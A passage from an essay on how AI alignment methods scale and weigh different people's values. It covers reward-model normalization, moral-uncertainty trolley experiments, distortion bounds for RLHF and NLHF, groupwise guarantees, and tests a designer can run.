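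Asking raters about larger outcomes would change the scale. If they compared all 8×10⁹ shares with nothing, and again chose correctly 99% of the time under both values, each reward would differ by 4.6 between the whole stock and nothing. With the curves unchanged, v would then get its 351 million shares. By deciding which comparisons to show raters, a designer therefore also chooses a reference agent, perhaps without noticing.

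The second step of the argument is the weakest, because a neural network may extend the curves in ways that match nobody's values. Developers also usually penalize the trained model for moving far from the original one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their output probabilities. This keeps most outputs close to the kind that raters compared. But the penalty depends on how probable an output is, not on how large its effects are, and a short command that transfers a large sum of money may be very ordinary text.

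### Theories on trolley tracks

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) took a more explicit approach and normalized moral theories by their variance while an agent was learning. The agents moved around small grids containing versions of the trolley problem. In the basic version, a trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes.

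For each theory i, the system learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total value that the theory assigns to what will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. The system assumes that the agent will afterwards follow its actual compromise policy, not the policy that theory i would like best. It then divides Qᵢ by σᵢ, where

σᵢ² = the average, over situations s, of the variance of Qᵢ(s, a) across the available actions.

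The average covers the situations the agent meets under its own policy. The reference agent is therefore the AI system itself, so the scale fits the agent that acts. The drawback is that the scale and the policy depend on each other. Changing the credences changes what the agent does, which changes the situations it meets and therefore the scale. Both stabilized in the experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman also constructed a case in which they never do.

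Under this method, the more people were on the track, the less credence in utilitarianism the agent needed to divert the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman compared it with "Nash voting", in which a separate learner represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes. In the basic problem, both learners put all their votes on their favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. Nash voting became somewhat sensitive to the stakes when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and the learners had to save votes for the second.

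Another version gave the agent a "doomsday" action that neither theory ever favours.

| Theory | Divert the trolley | Let it run | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

The agent never chose doomsday, but in many cases adding that option changed its decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The extra option raises the variance of utilitarianism far more than that of deontology, so utilitarianism has less weight in the choice between the remaining options. Nash voting did not have this problem.

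A simplified calculation shows how large the effect is. It treats the problem as a single decision in which X is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 10. Without the doomsday action, an agent that sees ten people on the track diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 37%. Adding the doomsday action raises this threshold to 78%, even though the agent will never take that action. If doomsday harmed 3,000 people instead of 300, with the deontological score unchanged, the threshold would be 97%.

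Removing options that are worse under every theory would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubted that this fix would extend easily to more complex cases. Their grids are tiny by current standards, but the effect comes from the formula, so a larger network would not remove it.

### Weights that sum to one

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses a different explicit normalization. It represents a person's values as weights on several attributes of an outcome and rescales the weights to sum to one. It also allows a Euclidean version, in which the squares of the weights sum to one. Both versions represent the same preferences for one person, so the choice matters only when different people's values are added together. Someone who cares equally about four attributes has weights of 1/4 in the sum-to-one version and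 1/2 in the Euclidean version, while someone who cares about only one attribute has a weight of 1 in both. Switching to the Euclidean version therefore doubles the first person's influence relative to the second's.

This method also has an implicit reference agent. If each attribute runs from 0 to 1, the sum of the weights equals the utility gap between having every attribute at its worst and every attribute at its best. Making the weights sum to one is then range normalization for an agent who could improve every attribute at once, which a hospital with a limited supply of hearts cannot do.

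### What comparisons cannot recover

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang asked how much average utility a system loses by learning only from comparisons. They assume that every user's utility for every response lies between 0 and 1, and that all users choose with the same reliability β. They point out that this bound is weaker than unit-range normalization, which would stretch each user's utilities to run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, whereas here a user who cares little can have utilities of 0 and 0.01. But their assumptions also mean that users' utilities already share a unit, so the analysis presupposes a solution to the normalization problem.

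They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

even with unlimited users. Suppose users choose their worst response over their best 1% of the time. Then β is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34, so in the worst case the system achieves 43% of the possible average.

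Their proof uses a population in which a few people have a strong preference. Suppose β is 4.6 and 2.3% of users rate response a at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 97.7% rate a at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every response then wins half of its comparisons, so the data don't distinguish a from the others, even though its average utility is 0.023 and theirs is 0.0098. Because a choice probability cannot exceed 100%, a large utility difference changes it less per unit than a small one does, so the minority's strong preference cannot make up for its small size.

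The assumed ceiling of 1 matters more as systems become more capable. Suppose a system can offer outcomes worth up to 10 on the same scale, and people compare them with the same reliability per unit of utility. Dividing all utilities by 10 restores the ceiling but multiplies β by 10, to about 46. The best possible guarantee then worsens from 2.34 to about 23. When outcomes differ this widely in utility, people's choices are nearly certain, so they show which outcome people prefer but hardly anything about how strongly they prefer it.

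Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible guarantee. It searches for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture beats in pairwise comparisons. RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at most the square of the formula above (about 5.5 in the 1% case) when nothing limits how far the model may move from the original, but can grow exponentially with β under a KL limit.

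The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the options people compared and those the system can choose. In a version of Gölz and colleagues' example with β at 4.6, 4% of users rate responses a, b and c at 0, 1 and 0, and the other 96% rate them at 0.22, 0 and 1. Nearly all comparisons involve c, so people rarely compare a and b directly. Response b beats c 4.9% of the time and a beats c 4.6% of the time, so the reward model ranks b above a. If the original model almost never produces c, the KL limit restricts the trained model to a and b. It chooses b, even though b's average utility is 0.04 and a's is 0.21.

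### Guarantees for each group

Some groups can do badly even when the average is good. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible guarantee to every group in a list fixed in advance, even when the groups overlap. The method gives people in different groups different mixtures of responses. It still assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β.

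They tested it with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They used the rescaled ratings as utilities, but gave the learner only one simulated comparison per person. The six groups were everyone together and groups based on age, expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 under the new method and 1.28 under NLHF. NLHF did worse than serving the four coffees at random, which scored 1.12, because learning a single mixture for everyone helped the population as a whole but hurt several groups. These figures are for choices without noise, where the theoretical guarantee disappears. The results were similar with β at 4, with 1.09 for the new method and 1.27 for NLHF.

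Measuring each group against its own best result avoids part of the normalization problem. Multiplying the utilities of everyone in a group by 10 leaves that group's distortion unchanged, so nobody has to compare one group's units with another's. Within a group, the coffee study still treats the top of the rating scale as equally good for everyone. Distortion also depends on the zero point. If a method achieves 0.8 out of a possible 1, the distortion is 1.25, but adding 1 to every utility lowers it to 1.11.

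### Linear values in a rich future

These studies concern responses and coffees, which can't change anyone's utility very much. If AI systems help divide much larger resources, the results will depend on how many people then have roughly linear values. Forethought expects that decision-makers after very advanced AI arrives will be millions or even billions of times richer than people today, so most of their spending will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly.

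Those preferences need not be altruistic. Some people might want thousands of blissful copies of themselves, galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to themselves. Forethought roughly guesses that for every person with altruistic preferences, about ten will have approximately linear preferences of some kind. It also notes that billionaires today give away only around 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year. A human-realistic scale would therefore favour many values besides total utilitarianism, and its designers should not assume that the gains would go to good causes.

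Forethought also warns that Nash bargaining could give very different results before and after people become rich. Suppose one party has linear utility, the other has ln(1 + y) + y/1,000, and both get zero utility if they don't agree. The second party gets 34% of a stock of ten shares, 18% of a thousand shares and 50% of 8×10⁹ shares. A few shares satisfy the second party's strongest wants, so its portion falls at first as the stock grows, but eventually its small linear term dominates and it bargains like the first party. A designer who replaced the weighted sum with a bargain would still have to decide when the bargaining takes place.

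### What a designer can check

Each reference agent favours different people when an AI system divides resources among them.

| Scale set for | Who gains | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own powers | Holders of linear values and, among rivals for the same resources, the least powerful | People with identical values but different powers; powerful people who could refuse to take part |
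| A typical human | Holders of linear values, if the system controls much more than a human | People with diminishing-returns values, and those with concerns that arise only at large scale |
| The AI system itself | Neither kind of value by a wide margin, in the linear and logarithmic example | Anyone whose weight changes when the system gains new powers |
| An unboundedly capable agent | Holders of diminishing-returns values, if the system controls much less than everything | People with linear values, who may get nothing from small decisions |

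The third row is the easiest to defend to the people affected, because everyone faces the same system. But its results depend on which actions the designer assumes the system can take. As the doomsday action shows, those assumptions need as much scrutiny as the weights.

Several tests would show how far a proposed system depends on these choices:

- Recompute the weights for reference agents that control one share, a million shares and everything, and see which decisions change.
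- Add a harmful option that nobody favours. If the choice among the other options changes, take the scale only from options on the Pareto frontier.
- Give two simulated people the same values but different powers, and check that they receive the same weights.
- Refit the reward model after making one group's choices noisier, and again with comparisons of larger outcomes.
- Add a tiny linear component to every value that appears to level off.
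- Report the percentage of its own maximum that each value reaches. A respectable weighted total can conceal a value that gets almost nothing.

Some systems will fail the last test on any fixed scale. Suppose a system must divide one share between u and v in some decisions and 8×10⁹ shares in others. A fixed scale gives v a fixed number of shares, which must be below one for u to get anything from the single share. But one share brings v to only 3% of its maximum in the larger decision, so no fixed scale can give both values more than about 3% of their maximum in both decisions.

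A designer could set a new scale for each decision, but this kind of narrow normalization can lead to cyclic choices. Or the designer could limit the system to decisions of roughly the size its scale was built for, and require people to approve a new scale before it handles much larger ones. This limit would also let people postpone choosing a method for the largest decisions, as Dai preferred.
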